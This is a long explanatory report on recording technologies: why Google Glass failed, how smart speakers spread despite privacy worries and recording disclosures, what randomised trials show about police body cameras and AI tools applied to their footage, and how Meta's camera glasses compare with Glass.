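Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had championed the project, gave a different explanation in May 2025. According to TechRadar's *I made a lot of mistakes with Google Glass* (2025), he said that he had known nothing about consumer electronics supply chains and so could not get the price down, and that Google should have polished the product before showing it off. Slashdot's *Google's Brin* lists privacy concerns about the conspicuous camera among the problems he named, but the remark it quotes, that the new design "looks like normal glasses without that thing in front", may be about appearance. Brin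 was introducing Google's next glasses at the time, and the new partners and AI were supposed to fix the faults he admitted to.

### Looks, price, battery and use

Surveys from the period, collected by The Conversation, do not settle whether looks or privacy mattered more. In one, 90% of Americans said they would not wear Glass because of social awkwardness. In another, 72% said they would not wear it because of privacy. Their concerns included hackers getting at private data, which is a fear about owning the device rather than being filmed by a stranger. In a third survey, 12% were likely to buy any wearable device in 2015 and 2% were likely to buy smart glasses. Something about glasses in particular put people off, but most respondents did not want a smartwatch either.

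Price is the hardest explanation to assess, since Google never offered consumers a cheaper version. At $1,500, Glass cost more than most people could afford, and *Lessons from the Google Glass Debacle*, a student analysis from Harvard, points out that Google aimed it at young people who were especially unlikely to be able to afford it. But some Explorers stopped wearing Glass even after paying for it.

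Accounts from Explorers, the early users of Glass, are the best evidence on why it failed, though there are few of them. The writer of Bike Hugger, a cycling blog, liked its videos but stopped wearing it because of several uncomfortable moments and because his family would not engage with him while he had it on. He knew other Explorers who had stopped too. He doubted that recording was the problem, since people accept small action cameras, and concluded that Glass failed because "it was a computer on your head".

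Another Explorer, writing on the blog of the software firm Mobomo (2015), was harsher, calling Glass "all of the dork, none of the utility". The writer agreed that it looked silly but argued that people would have worn it anyway if it had been useful enough. Soldiers in the late 1800s strapped pocket watches to their wrists because it helped them coordinate manoeuvres, and wristwatches became fashionable only later. MarTech's *Google Glass* also listed the lack of a compelling use first among its reasons for the failure.

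If this is right, the social explanations and the practical one are connected. Wearers had to put up with people staring, asking whether they were on camera or refusing to talk, and they would do so only if Glass offered enough in return. A phone could already do most of what Glass did, such as showing messages and directions or taking a quick photo, without attracting stares. Battery life made matters worse, because the hands-free filming that Bike Hugger's writer enjoyed drained the battery fastest.

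### Glass at work

The workplace edition is a partial test of why Glass failed with consumers, because Google kept the camera and changed nearly everything else. Boeing and General Electric tried it in their factories before Google offered it to other companies in 2017. According to PhoneArena's *Google stops sales of Google Glass to businesses* (2023), the farm machinery maker AGCO used Glass to cut production time on some equipment by up to 25%, and the second edition cost $999. That edition had a sharper camera than the Explorers' model and a battery with over 40% more capacity.

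Doctors had found uses for the original Glass. Bentley University describes a surgeon at Duke who used it during surgery to record the operation, consult colleagues and look up medical information. A company called Augmedix let doctors stream appointments to remote assistants, who wrote up the notes, and hundreds of people were trying the system by mid-2015. In a 2014 Australian trial, five new mothers wore Glass so that breastfeeding counsellors could watch through the camera and advise them.

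These situations are more intimate than an evening in a bar, so people cannot have objected simply to a camera on somebody's face. The person in front of the camera knew what it was for, and a doctor could ask permission first, as most of the café customers had wanted. Glass also suited the work better than a phone because the wearer's hands were busy.

Price, battery, purpose and setting all changed together, so the test's result fits the practical explanations as well as the privacy one. Also, when factory workers wear the glasses because their employer issued them, their use doesn't show that anyone is happy with the camera.

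Glass lasted less than six more years in workplaces, even though it had a useful purpose there and did not anger strangers. Google's *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023) gives no reason for ending sales. CRN's *New Reality* (2023) places the decision among cuts that several technology companies were making to similar products in an uncertain economy.

Korn (2023), in *Google to stop selling Google Glass smart glasses, shifting focus to AR*, attributes the consumer failure of Glass to its camera, price and look. Sales records cannot show which of these was to blame, because people who refused Glass refused all three at once. Comparison with similar products is more useful. Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which look like ordinary sunglasses, later sold in the millions with a camera in the frame, so a camera alone does not prevent smart glasses from selling, though Meta's also cost much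 less than the $1,500 Glass. The closest thing to a direct test of the privacy explanation would have been a version of Glass without a camera, which Google never sold.

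## Why did smart speakers spread although many people distrusted them?

Smart speakers spread because they were cheap and useful from the first day, and because people who distrusted them could choose not to buy one, as many did. A speaker in somebody's kitchen rarely affects a neighbour who distrusts it, whereas people wore Google Glass around others who distrusted it. Smart speakers were also less successful than their wide ownership implies, since owners mostly asked for music, the weather and timers, and Amazon reportedly lost billions of dollars on the business.

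### From the wake word to the company's servers

A smart speaker keeps the last few moments of sound in a buffer that it constantly overwrites, while a small program checks that sound for the wake word. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) reports that on one Amazon Echo, the model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than two megabytes and used about half of a modest processor's time. A model that small can recognize a few words but not a whole conversation, so the rest of the processing happens on the company's servers.

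When the program detects the wake word, the speaker lights up. According to Amazon, the audio it then sends includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word. A larger model on the company's servers can then check whether anybody said the wake word and cut a false activation short, but by then the company has already received some of the audio.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured how often false activations happen. They put speakers running the assistants of Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, more than a million words. The test ran twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where Microsoft's speaker was not on sale. They filmed the speakers' lights and counted an activation as false if the subtitles showed that nobody had said the wake word.

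The highest rate of false activations was 0.95 an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. Most were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch part of a private conversation. They were also hard to predict, because most of the lines that had triggered a speaker did so again less than a quarter of the time when the researchers replayed them.

More reassuringly, the speakers did not record constantly, and their lights were a good guide to when they were recording. For Amazon and Google speakers, camera footage of the light matched the list of recordings in the owner's account for at least 96% of false activations. Television also has more speech per hour than life at home. A household that spoke 20,000 words a day near the speaker most prone to false activations would trigger it falsely about three times a day.

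### How many people own one

Amazon released the first Echo in November 2014, and Google, Apple and Microsoft followed with their own speakers. According to Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026*, the share of people aged 12 and over in the United States who owned a smart speaker rose from 7% in 2017 to 23% in 2019 and 33% in 2021. It then stayed between 33% and 36% until 2025 and reached 39% in January 2026, or about 112 million people.

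Other recent figures are broadly consistent with this. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) reports that 35% of adults owned one in February. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey in which half of American households with internet access had a smart speaker or a smart display (a speaker with a screen). This figure is higher partly because it counts households and includes displays.

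Sales are no longer growing. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that worldwide shipments will fall by 6% this year. It attributes the decline to tight household budgets, few new features, owners keeping their speakers longer, and competition from assistants on phones and televisions, and does not list privacy as a cause.

Amazon has replaced the old Alexa with Alexa+, which uses generative AI and can hold longer conversations. Amazon (2026) said in October that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using what it calls the new Alexa experiences, and were talking to Alexa two to three times more. This is not a count of speakers, because Prime subscribers get Alexa+ free and can use it on tablets, in an app and on the web, as Hively (2026) explains in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. Constantin (2026) reports in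 *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that Amazon's shopping assistant, also called Alexa, had more than 400 million users in a year. Amazon has not said how many people talk to Alexa+ through a speaker at home.

### Who bought one and who refused

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, studied 17 smart speaker owners and 17 people who had considered buying one but decided against it. In July 2017 the owners kept a diary for a week, noting when they used the speaker, when they thought of using it but did not, and when it started by accident. The researchers then interviewed the owners at home, and they interviewed the non-owners on campus.

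Owners mostly bought a speaker for convenience. They wanted to ask for the weather or put on music without using their hands, which one owner found especially helpful when holding a baby. Eleven owners also liked being among the first to have new technology. Fifteen put the speaker in one of the busiest parts of the home, and many moved it around until it picked up their voices best. None mentioned privacy as a reason for where they put it.

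Of the 17 non-owners, nine did not think a speaker would be useful enough to justify buying one, much like the Glass owners who found little use for their devices. The other eight objected to having a microphone in their home that a company or a hacker might use to listen in. Several did not believe that a company would keep to its terms of service, since it could change them at any time. These proportions may not hold for the wider public, because the study recruited only around one university and left out people who had decided against a speaker mainly because of its price.

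Owners had heard the privacy concerns but dismissed them. Some said they were too uninteresting to spy on. Others reasoned that a company could not afford to store and search everything. Lau and colleagues respond that a company could still collect everything about one person if compelled to. One owner, who had already given Amazon a lot of information, said, "I don't think a little bit more matters." Scholars have called this attitude resignation.

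### What owners knew about their recordings

Early in 2019, many smart speaker owners did not know that Amazon and Google kept their recordings. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 American owners that February for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*. Their browser extension fetched each participant's recordings from Amazon or Google and played back up to five at random, so the questions were about things the participant or someone else in the house had actually said. The researchers did not hear the recordings.

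Of the respondents, 48% correctly said that the company kept the audio of their commands indefinitely, 41% thought it kept the audio only for a while, and 4% thought it kept nothing. 56% did not know that they could look through their old recordings, and only about 8% had ever deleted one.

Most participants were not much troubled by the recordings they heard. They would have deleted about a quarter of them, and 72% had never had a privacy concern about the speaker. But for 47% of the recordings, they considered it unacceptable for the company to keep them forever, which was the default at both companies. They objected to a person reviewing 31% of the recordings, compared with 15% for a computer.

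In more than 10% of the recordings, the speaker had accidentally picked up the television, noise or people who were not talking to it. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers had first removed recordings the assistant had marked as mistakes. The sample probably also understates concern, because it included no one who had refused to buy a speaker, and people who worry about privacy are less likely to install a researcher's browser extension.

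### The disclosures of 2019

In April 2019, two months after that survey, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of staff and contractors listening to recordings from Echo speakers. *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019) describes them transcribing ordinary requests to turn off the lights or play Taylor Swift. Threatpost adds that reviewers in places such as Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania reviewed up to 1,000 clips a shift, some of them upsetting, and that Amazon used the results to improve its speech software. These recordings had therefore reached training, the last step in the capture chain.

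Amazon replied that reviewers heard only a small sample of recordings, according to 6abc's *Thousands of Amazon employees listening to Alexa questions, report says* (2019). That may well be true, but a small share of so many recordings is still a large number. If 2,000 reviewers each heard 1,000 clips in a shift, together they would hear two million.

In July 2019 a contractor gave a Belgian broadcaster more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings, according to VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. SiliconANGLE's *Privacy fail* (2019) reports that 153 of them were made by mistake, when nobody had said the wake words, and that the leak included recordings of domestic violence and confidential business calls. The mistaken recordings were about 15% of the total, although the contractor may not have chosen the clips at random. MIT Technology Review (2019)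 noted that Google's privacy policy did not mention human listeners.

Later that month the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors also reviewed recordings made by its assistant, Siri, and regularly overheard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple said it used less than 1% of daily requests for these reviews. It stopped them in August, apologised and resumed them only for customers who agreed. Google also made human review optional and turned it off by default. Amazon let customers opt out.

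### Court cases and settlements

In the main US government case, the Justice Department, acting for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused Amazon in May 2023 of breaking the federal law on children's online privacy. According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes kept the written transcripts after parents asked it to delete the recordings. The FTC argued that the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement also barred it from creating or improving products with recordings that customers had asked it to delete.

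Owners also sued over false activations. In January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million, up to $20 per device, to settle claims that Siri had recorded people who had not tried to activate it. A year later, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a similar case. Both companies denied wrongdoing. In July 2025, a federal judge in Seattle allowed a case against Amazon to proceed on behalf of Alexa users nationwide.

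These sums were small for the companies. Apple was earning about $94 billion a year, so its settlement cost about nine hours of profit. The rule on deleted recordings in the children's case probably mattered more than the payments, because it governed what Amazon may do with the data.

### Did people stop buying or using them?

Ownership kept rising after the disclosures. In Edison Research's surveys, 23% of Americans owned a speaker in 2019 and 27% did in 2020. That was a gain of four points, compared with five the year before and six the year after. The market research firm Strategy Analytics counted 147 million speakers shipped worldwide in 2019, 70% more than in 2018.

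People did become more worried. *Privacy concerns rise significantly* (2020) reports that 46% of American adults were moderately or very concerned about smart speakers and privacy in January 2019, and 53% a year later. One in three consumers gave privacy as a reason to avoid buying one. Sales might therefore have grown faster without the disclosures, but any effect was too small to interrupt the growth, which stalled only after 2021, well after the worst of the news.

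There is less evidence on use than on ownership, because ownership figures include people who have unplugged their speakers. *Privacy and Smart Speakers* surveyed people in Britain who used Amazon and Google speakers. Their strongest concern was outsiders such as contractors listening, but few did anything to protect their privacy. Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* suggests the same pattern, citing a Pew survey in which more than half of owners were at least somewhat concerned about the data their speakers collected, and a separate study in which 11% had ever deleted their history.

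### The option Amazon removed in 2025

From 2021, Americans with one of three Echo models could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", with which the speaker transcribed their speech itself and sent Amazon only the text. In March 2025, Amazon told these owners by email that the option would end on the 28th because its new generative AI features needed the computing power of Amazon's servers.

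Amazon moved these owners to a setting under which it deletes each recording after handling the request. Their recordings used to stop at the third step of the capture chain and now reach the fourth, so the owners have to trust Amazon to delete recordings that they could previously keep from it.

Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of its customers had used the setting. This is weak evidence that people did not want it, because most Echo owners did not have a model that offered it. Malkin and colleagues had also found that most owners did not know about a much simpler control. The newest Echo Dot has a chip for on-device processing, but Amazon says it is for detecting conversation better and filtering out background noise, so it does not restore the old setting.

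### Why did people accept them?

Low prices helped smart speakers spread. Amazon launched the Echo at $199, or $99 for Prime members, and by 2016 was selling the smaller Echo Dot for about $50, a thirtieth of the price of Glass. Six of the 17 owners in Lau's study said they had bought theirs on sale and would not have paid full price, and three others had received theirs as gifts. A low price makes it easy to try something whose use is uncertain, but it does not explain why people kept talking to the speaker.

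Their clear everyday use better explains why smart speakers spread. Fifteen of the owners in Lau's study used their speakers daily, although most had narrowed their use to a few habits after the first weeks. Fourteen of the 17 diaries mentioned playing music. A speaker does these modest tasks more easily than a phone, particularly for someone who is cooking. Lifelogging cameras and Glass offered most of their owners no such everyday use.

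The fixed place in the home matters for practical as well as social reasons. A speaker plugs into the wall, so using it takes none of the daily effort that lifelogging cameras required. The owner also chooses which room it goes in and can unplug it, as one of Malkin's participants did before sensitive conversations.

The remaining explanation, that speakers do not record strangers, is only partly right. About a third of the recordings that Malkin's participants heard were of other people in the household, and 4% were of guests. Seven of Lau's owners had visitors who used the speaker. These bystanders had not accepted any terms of service either, and the owners knew it. Participants sometimes wanted to delete a recording because it contained a guest's voice or, more often, a child's. Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021), in *Owning and Sharing*, interviewed people about such tensions around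 shared speakers.

Still, unlike the customers in a Seattle bar, these bystanders are usually family or friends who know whose device it is and can ask for it to be switched off. Most of what a speaker records is also said to it deliberately. A speaker lights up and answers aloud, which removes much of the uncertainty that troubled the café customers.

A clear use therefore seems the most important explanation, since people who saw no use for a speaker refused it even when they had no privacy worries. The low price and ease of owning one made it easier to find out whether it was useful. The social setting explains why people who disliked speakers did not turn others against buying them. The 61% of Americans who do not own one matter as much here as the 39% who do, because nobody has to visit a home with a speaker in the way that people have to share a street with someone wearing a camera.

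### Simple commands and large losses

Smart speakers have put millions of microphones in living rooms but have supplied rather little personal context. Morris (2018) reported a 2018 survey in which 70% of owners asked their speakers to play music, 64% asked for the weather and only 17% ordered food. Of the recordings that Malkin and colleagues sampled, the largest single group (15%) contained only the wake word. Another 14% were requests to play something, and 11% were commands to change the volume or otherwise control playback.

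The typical participant had owned a speaker for 14 months and had 1,850 recordings on it, or a little over four a day. The true number was somewhat higher, because the extension stopped downloading after 90 seconds. If each recording lasted five seconds, Amazon or Google received about 20 seconds of speech a day from a typical participant's household.

Figures that Amazon released in Japan this October, reported by the Japanese news site Tanonews (2026), suggest that the uses have not changed much. Customers there had played more than 520 million hours of music on Echo speakers in a year and used Alexa to control appliances such as lights and air conditioners 2.6 billion times. An hour of music gives some indication of a person's taste, but the owner may have spoken only one sentence to start it.

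Simple commands were bad for Amazon's business too. The company sold speakers at around cost, expecting owners to spend more in its store. In 2018 The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year. Business Insider reported in 2022 that the division that included Alexa lost more than $3 billion in a single quarter. The Wall Street Journal later put the losses of Amazon's devices business at more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That business also includes Kindle readers and Ring doorbells, and the speakers' share of the losses is not public. Amazon now charges $99.99 for a new Echo Dot, about twice the 2016 price, which suggests it is less willing to lose money on each one.

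Alexa+ may change this, since people can hold conversations with it and ask it to do longer tasks. If the owners in Malkin's survey talked to Alexa three times as often, as Amazon says some customers do, they would make about 13 requests a day. Each might contain more information than a request for a song, such as the date of a dinner and who is coming. Amazon has also added a camera to one of its larger speakers for an extra $30, so that an owner can hold up a cereal box and ask Alexa to reorder it. The conversations and the camera both still rely on triggered capture.

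The Carnegie Mellon account found that speaker owners often did not want more personalisation, and that even fewer wanted it if it meant collecting more data. *Investigating Users’ Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019) asked people about an assistant that would listen to conversations without a wake word. People were more willing to share a conversation if they did not find it sensitive, thought the service useful and were comfortable with it, or already owned a voice assistant. Speaker owners may therefore be the most likely first customers for a device that listens all day, such as the wristband from Bee, which Amazon (2026) now connects to Alexa+.

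## What do police body cameras show about recording that is required?

Body cameras spread through American policing because governments and police departments required them, but they have achieved little of what supporters hoped for. Trials have found a modest fall in complaints against officers but no reliable fall in the use of force. The cameras have also given police large archives of video, and companies now sell AI software that puts the footage to new uses.

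### The wearer is an employee

People who bought Glass or a lifelogging camera chose to record. Police officers, like the factory workers whose employers issued them Glass, usually have no such choice. The police department buys the camera, controls the recordings and writes the rules on when to record.

Body cameras also differ from the SenseCam in purpose. A SenseCam recorded the day for the wearer's own benefit, whereas supporters of body cameras wanted a record that other people could use to judge the wearer. But the camera points outwards from the officer's chest, so the footage mostly shows whoever the officer is dealing with. A woman who calls the police about a burglary becomes the main subject of a recording meant as a check on the officer, made by a device she did not choose and cannot switch off.

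### How the cameras spread

In 2013, 32% of local police departments gave body cameras to at least some of their officers, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Local Police Departments, 2013* (2015). By 2016, the Bureau found, 47% of the country's 15,328 general-purpose law enforcement agencies, which also include sheriffs' offices and state police, had them. In 2020, about 62% of local police departments and 68% of sheriffs' offices had cameras, according to the Department of Justice's *Sheriffs’ Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (2023).

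The newest figure for how many police agencies have body cameras comes from a 2025 survey reported in *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026). Of the 699 agencies that responded, 640 (91.6%) had cameras. The true share is probably lower, because only 28% of the agencies contacted responded and those with cameras had more reason to.

Much of the demand for body cameras came from outside the police. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a series of killings of Black Americans, many of which made national news because passers-by filmed them on their phones. Purchases jumped in 2015 and 2016, after a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot Michael Brown, and again between 2020 and 2022, after a Minneapolis officer killed George Floyd.

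Public money helped police agencies buy body cameras. In September 2015 the Justice Department announced $23.2 million in grants to 73 local agencies in 32 states, according to Ballotpedia's *Police body camera use in the United States*. But 60% of the agencies with cameras in the 2025 survey had bought them without a grant. Agencies in 20 states reported that state law or policy required cameras. Of the 59 agencies without cameras, 46 cited cost and only three cited a lack of support from officers or the community.

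### Did the cameras change behavior?

Supporters expected both officers and the people they dealt with to behave better on camera. The first randomised trial, which began in February 2012 in Rialto, a Californian city with 54 frontline officers, seemed to confirm this. In *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland describe randomly assigning 489 shifts to cameras and 499 to none over a year. On shifts with cameras, officers had to record every encounter with the public, except for sexual assaults on minors and conversations with informants, and tell people that they were recording.

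In the Rialto trial, officers used force in 8 incidents on camera shifts and 17 on shifts without cameras. Complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. Both results are uncertain. With only 25 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of incidents on shifts without cameras to those on camera shifts ran from 0.9 to 4.8, a range that includes 1, or no difference. The complaints figure compares one year with another, and two of the three complaints came from camera shifts. Force also fell across the whole department, from 67 incidents to 25. Ariel and his co-authors thought that officers had carried their better habits into shifts without cameras, but other changes in Rialto that year could also have contributed. One of the co-authors, William Farrar, was the city's police chief.

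Ariel then led ten similar trials in eight police forces, covering 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) found in *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* that cameras had no effect on the use of force on average. Assaults on officers were 15% more common on shifts with cameras, at 25 for every 1,000 arrests compared with 22 on shifts without them. Two small sites accounted for much of this increase, which was no longer statistically significant when they were excluded.

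The Washington, DC, police ran a larger trial as they introduced cameras in 2015 and 2016. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned officers instead of shifts, so that 1,189 officers had cameras and 1,035 did not. They compared official records for about seven months after each district received its cameras. The officers with cameras reported slightly more uses of force, by an estimated 74 per 1,000 officers a year, and drew slightly more complaints, but chance could easily explain both differences. The effects were small and statistically insignificant in all seven police districts.

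Lum and colleagues combined 30 studies completed by September 2019 in a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. Officers with cameras received 16.6% fewer complaints, with a confidence interval from 30% fewer to 0.7% fewer. They used force 6.8% less often, but the interval ran from 19.5% less to 7.9% more. Complaints may have fallen because officers behaved better, or because people were less willing to complain once they knew that a video existed.

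Rialto's dramatic result probably owed much to its small size and to comparing one year with the next. Its strict recording rules may explain some of the rest. Yokum and colleagues considered whether body cameras made no difference in Washington because phones and security cameras already filmed so much of what the police did. They looked separately at the use of force at night, when fewer other cameras are around, and again found no effect.

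Another possible reason is that trials that assign cameras by shift understate the effect, because the same officers work with and without them. The Oregon Knowledge Bank, summarising another paper from the ten trials, notes that the effect on complaints carried over to shifts without cameras. The Washington trial avoided most of this problem by assigning cameras to particular officers, although about a third of calls still involved officers both with and without cameras. Use of force and complaints there did not change noticeably after cameras were introduced, among officers with or without them.

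The theory also requires people to notice the camera. In three studies that Lum and colleagues cite, most people could not remember whether the officer had worn one. The café customers who sat near a researcher in camera glasses were often unaware of the camera too.

### Who decides when to record?

Body cameras use triggered capture, since the officer presses a button to start recording, but a strict rule leaves the officer little choice about when to press it. Officers in Washington had to start recording as soon as the dispatcher sent them on a call or when they began any police action of their own. If officers obey such a rule, the result is close to continuous capture of their dealings with the public.

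Police officers often do not record when they are required to. All the sites in Ariel's ten trials had agreed that officers would record every encounter from the moment they left the car. In *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) checked compliance against data from the cameras. They counted a violation when a shift assigned no cameras produced a minute of footage, or when a shift assigned cameras produced none.

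Only three of the ten sites followed the rules, and the use of force there was 37% lower on camera shifts than on shifts without cameras. At four sites, officers used their own judgement on both kinds of shift, and cameras made no difference to the use of force. At the other three, officers left the cameras behind when they were supposed to but chose when to record on camera shifts, and the use of force was 71% higher on those shifts than on shifts without cameras.

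Force may have increased because officers waited to start recording until an encounter had turned hostile, and turning on the camera at that point made it worse. Ariel and colleagues recommend starting the recording early and announcing it. But the trials randomly assigned cameras to shifts and did not randomly assign strict or loose rules to police forces. With three or four sites in each group, some other difference between the forces could be responsible. Officers also reported their own use of force, and a camera may have made them more careful to report it. The Campbell review found some support for the idea that limiting discretion reduces force, but concluded that more evidence was needed.

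Washington's officers seem to have followed the rules better. Those with cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for those without. On 98% of days in 2016, the department averaged at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended. This measure can overstate compliance, because two videos of one call can make up for a missing video of another.

Some cameras start recording automatically, for example when an officer draws a weapon, which would remove the officer's choice at the moments that matter most. Only eight agencies (1.3%) in the survey by Henry and colleagues reported having this feature, so it has changed little so far. Buffers are much more common. At 85% of agencies, the cameras save a short period from before the officer presses the button. Like a smart speaker waiting for its wake word, a camera with a buffer captures continuously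 but keeps only what surrounds a trigger.

### Why officers and their critics both accepted cameras

Officers and their critics both supported cameras, mostly because each expected them to hold the other side to account. In surveys reviewed by Lum and colleagues, officers liked cameras from the start or came to like them with use, probably because footage could protect them from false complaints and one-sided phone videos. Some officers doubted that cameras would change their own conduct. In the 2025 survey, 98% of agencies agreed that cameras protect officers from unwarranted complaints, while 67% agreed that they help uncover misconduct that might otherwise go unnoticed.

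Police unions challenged parts of the camera programmes in court. After no officer in Boston volunteered for a trial in 2016, the patrol officers' union tried to stop the police commissioner from assigning cameras to 100 officers, and lost. New York's largest police union sued in 2018 to prevent the department from releasing footage without a court order. An appeals court ruled against the union the following year.

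Civil liberties groups were on the other side of that argument. The American Civil Liberties Union and Black Lives Matter had urged departments to adopt cameras. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition, also supported cameras but wanted rules to protect the people being filmed. It later scored the policies of 75 departments. The groups had good reason to insist on rules for release, because footage that only the police can watch protects officers much better than it protects anyone else.

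In a 2015 poll cited by Ballotpedia, 88% of respondents supported body cameras, though Lum and colleagues note that support varied with race and background. The poll doesn't measure how people feel just after an officer has filmed them in a crisis. Police and community leaders feared that cameras would discourage some victims from reporting crimes, which is one reason many policies make exceptions for sexual assaults and informants.

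### How long the footage stays

Recording rules also cover what happens to the video afterwards. By 2016, 86% of the agencies that had bought cameras had a formal policy or were writing one. Henry and colleagues asked how long agencies would keep the video of a traffic stop that ended in a written warning, with no arrest, complaint or use of force. Most (58%) would keep it for a month to a year, 31% for one to five years, and 3% indefinitely.

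Each Washington officer with a camera recorded 665 videos a year averaging 11 minutes, or about 120 hours. At that rate, the 1,189 officers in the trial who had cameras would have recorded roughly 145,000 hours a year between them. An officer's footage comes to about 20 minutes a day, compared with about 20 seconds of speech from a typical household with a smart speaker.

About 72% of agencies store their footage with an outside company's cloud service. Their recordings therefore reach the fifth step of the capture chain, although the company holds them on the department's behalf. Another 27% or so keep footage on their own systems. Both groups store it deliberately, because footage can serve as evidence only if someone keeps it. The main pressure to delete it is cost. More than half of the agencies called storage costs a significant problem, and about as many said the same of redaction,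 which means blurring faces and removing other private details before release. For a 30-minute traffic stop filmed by two officers, 41% of agencies estimated that redaction would take one to two hours of staff time.

### What AI does with the footage

Axon, which supplied Rialto's cameras under its former name, Taser, now sells Draft One, software that turns body camera audio into a draft police report. Axon says this halves the time officers spend on reports. In October 2026, short-staffed police departments were using the software or considering it, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

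The evidence that AI report writing saves police time is weak. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it (Techdirt, *Anchorage Police Department*, 2025). Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, compared the time stamps on reports by officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, with and without the software, and found that it did not make them faster. But a sergeant in Heber City, Utah, says AI report writing saves him six to eight hours a week. His department also received a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background.

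Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), which is openly hostile to the product, collects these cases and emails that Forbes obtained from the police in Lafayette, Indiana. Officers there had spent seven months testing Form One, a simpler Axon tool that fills in names and addresses. One complained that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes because he had to correct so many mistakes. Axon replied that Lafayette had been using an early version.

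Mistakes matter more if nobody can trace them, and Draft One does not keep its original draft, so a defence lawyer cannot tell which sentences the officer wrote and which the software wrote. EFF investigated Draft One and concluded that Axon seemed to have designed it to avoid audits (Techdirt, *Axon’s Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency*, 2025). The lawyer can still compare the report with the video if the department has not deleted the footage.

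Automated review is closer to the cameras' original purpose. Departments record far more than supervisors can watch, so supervisors usually review only incidents involving force or a complaint, plus a few random videos. Software can transcribe every recording and search for patterns in how officers speak to people, and some products also analyse the images. The cameras may have changed so little partly because officers know that hardly anyone watches their footage, and automated review would be a way to test this. Only 20 agencies in the 2025 survey had adopted it, and another 43 were considering it.

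Police body cameras introduced for transparency can also be used to identify members of the public. In 2023, the Canadian province of Alberta required all its police to wear cameras. The Daily Herald reported that the province described this as a transparency measure that would also provide better evidence and speed up the handling of complaints. In December 2025, up to 50 officers in Edmonton, the provincial capital, began wearing Axon cameras that checked people's faces against a police list. According to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, the police had flagged 6,341 people.

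The facial recognition ran automatically. According to Biometric Update, officers on duty received no alerts and specialists reviewed the matches later, so the trial tested whether the technology worked, not what officers would do with it. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a fault stopped the matching for a week and that the police asked for three more weeks. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto lab, called the trial probably "the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had seen in Canada.

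Edmonton's trial used new recordings, but facial recognition software could also search an archive, and a department that keeps footage of traffic stops for five years would have a long record of who was where. Rules written for the cameras' original purpose may not prevent such searches. Axon had earlier paused sales of facial recognition to police after civil liberties groups objected and studies found that the technology made more mistakes with some groups than others. The pause was the company's own decision, and by the time Axon reversed it, Alberta's police already had to wear the cameras.

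## Why did camera glasses sell in millions after Glass, and has the 2026 backlash slowed them?

Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica have sold millions of Ray-Ban Meta glasses because the glasses look normal, cost about a fifth as much as Google Glass, and are useful for music and calls as well as filming. Sales growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, after months of complaints about men secretly filming women. The complaints may have reduced sales, but cheaper models, new rivals and an unusually strong 2025 could also explain the slowdown. The backlash has more clearly affected some owners, who have kept their glasses but wear them less.

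### What Meta did differently

Ray-Ban Meta glasses went on sale in 2023, eight years after Google stopped selling Glass to consumers. The prices of Meta's glasses in the table come from Sataua's *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans* (2026) and Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*.

| | Google Glass | Meta's glasses |
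|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,500 | From $299 for the frames launched in June 2026, and from $224 for the first generation |
| Looks | A small computer on a spectacle frame | Ordinary glasses or sunglasses |
| Brand | Google | Ray-Ban, Oakley and, since June 2026, Meta |
| Display | Near one eye, where other people could see it | None on most models |
| Sign of recording | The display lit up, as it also did for directions | A white light flashes |
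| Everyday uses | Messages, directions, quick photos and video | Music, calls, translation, photos and video |

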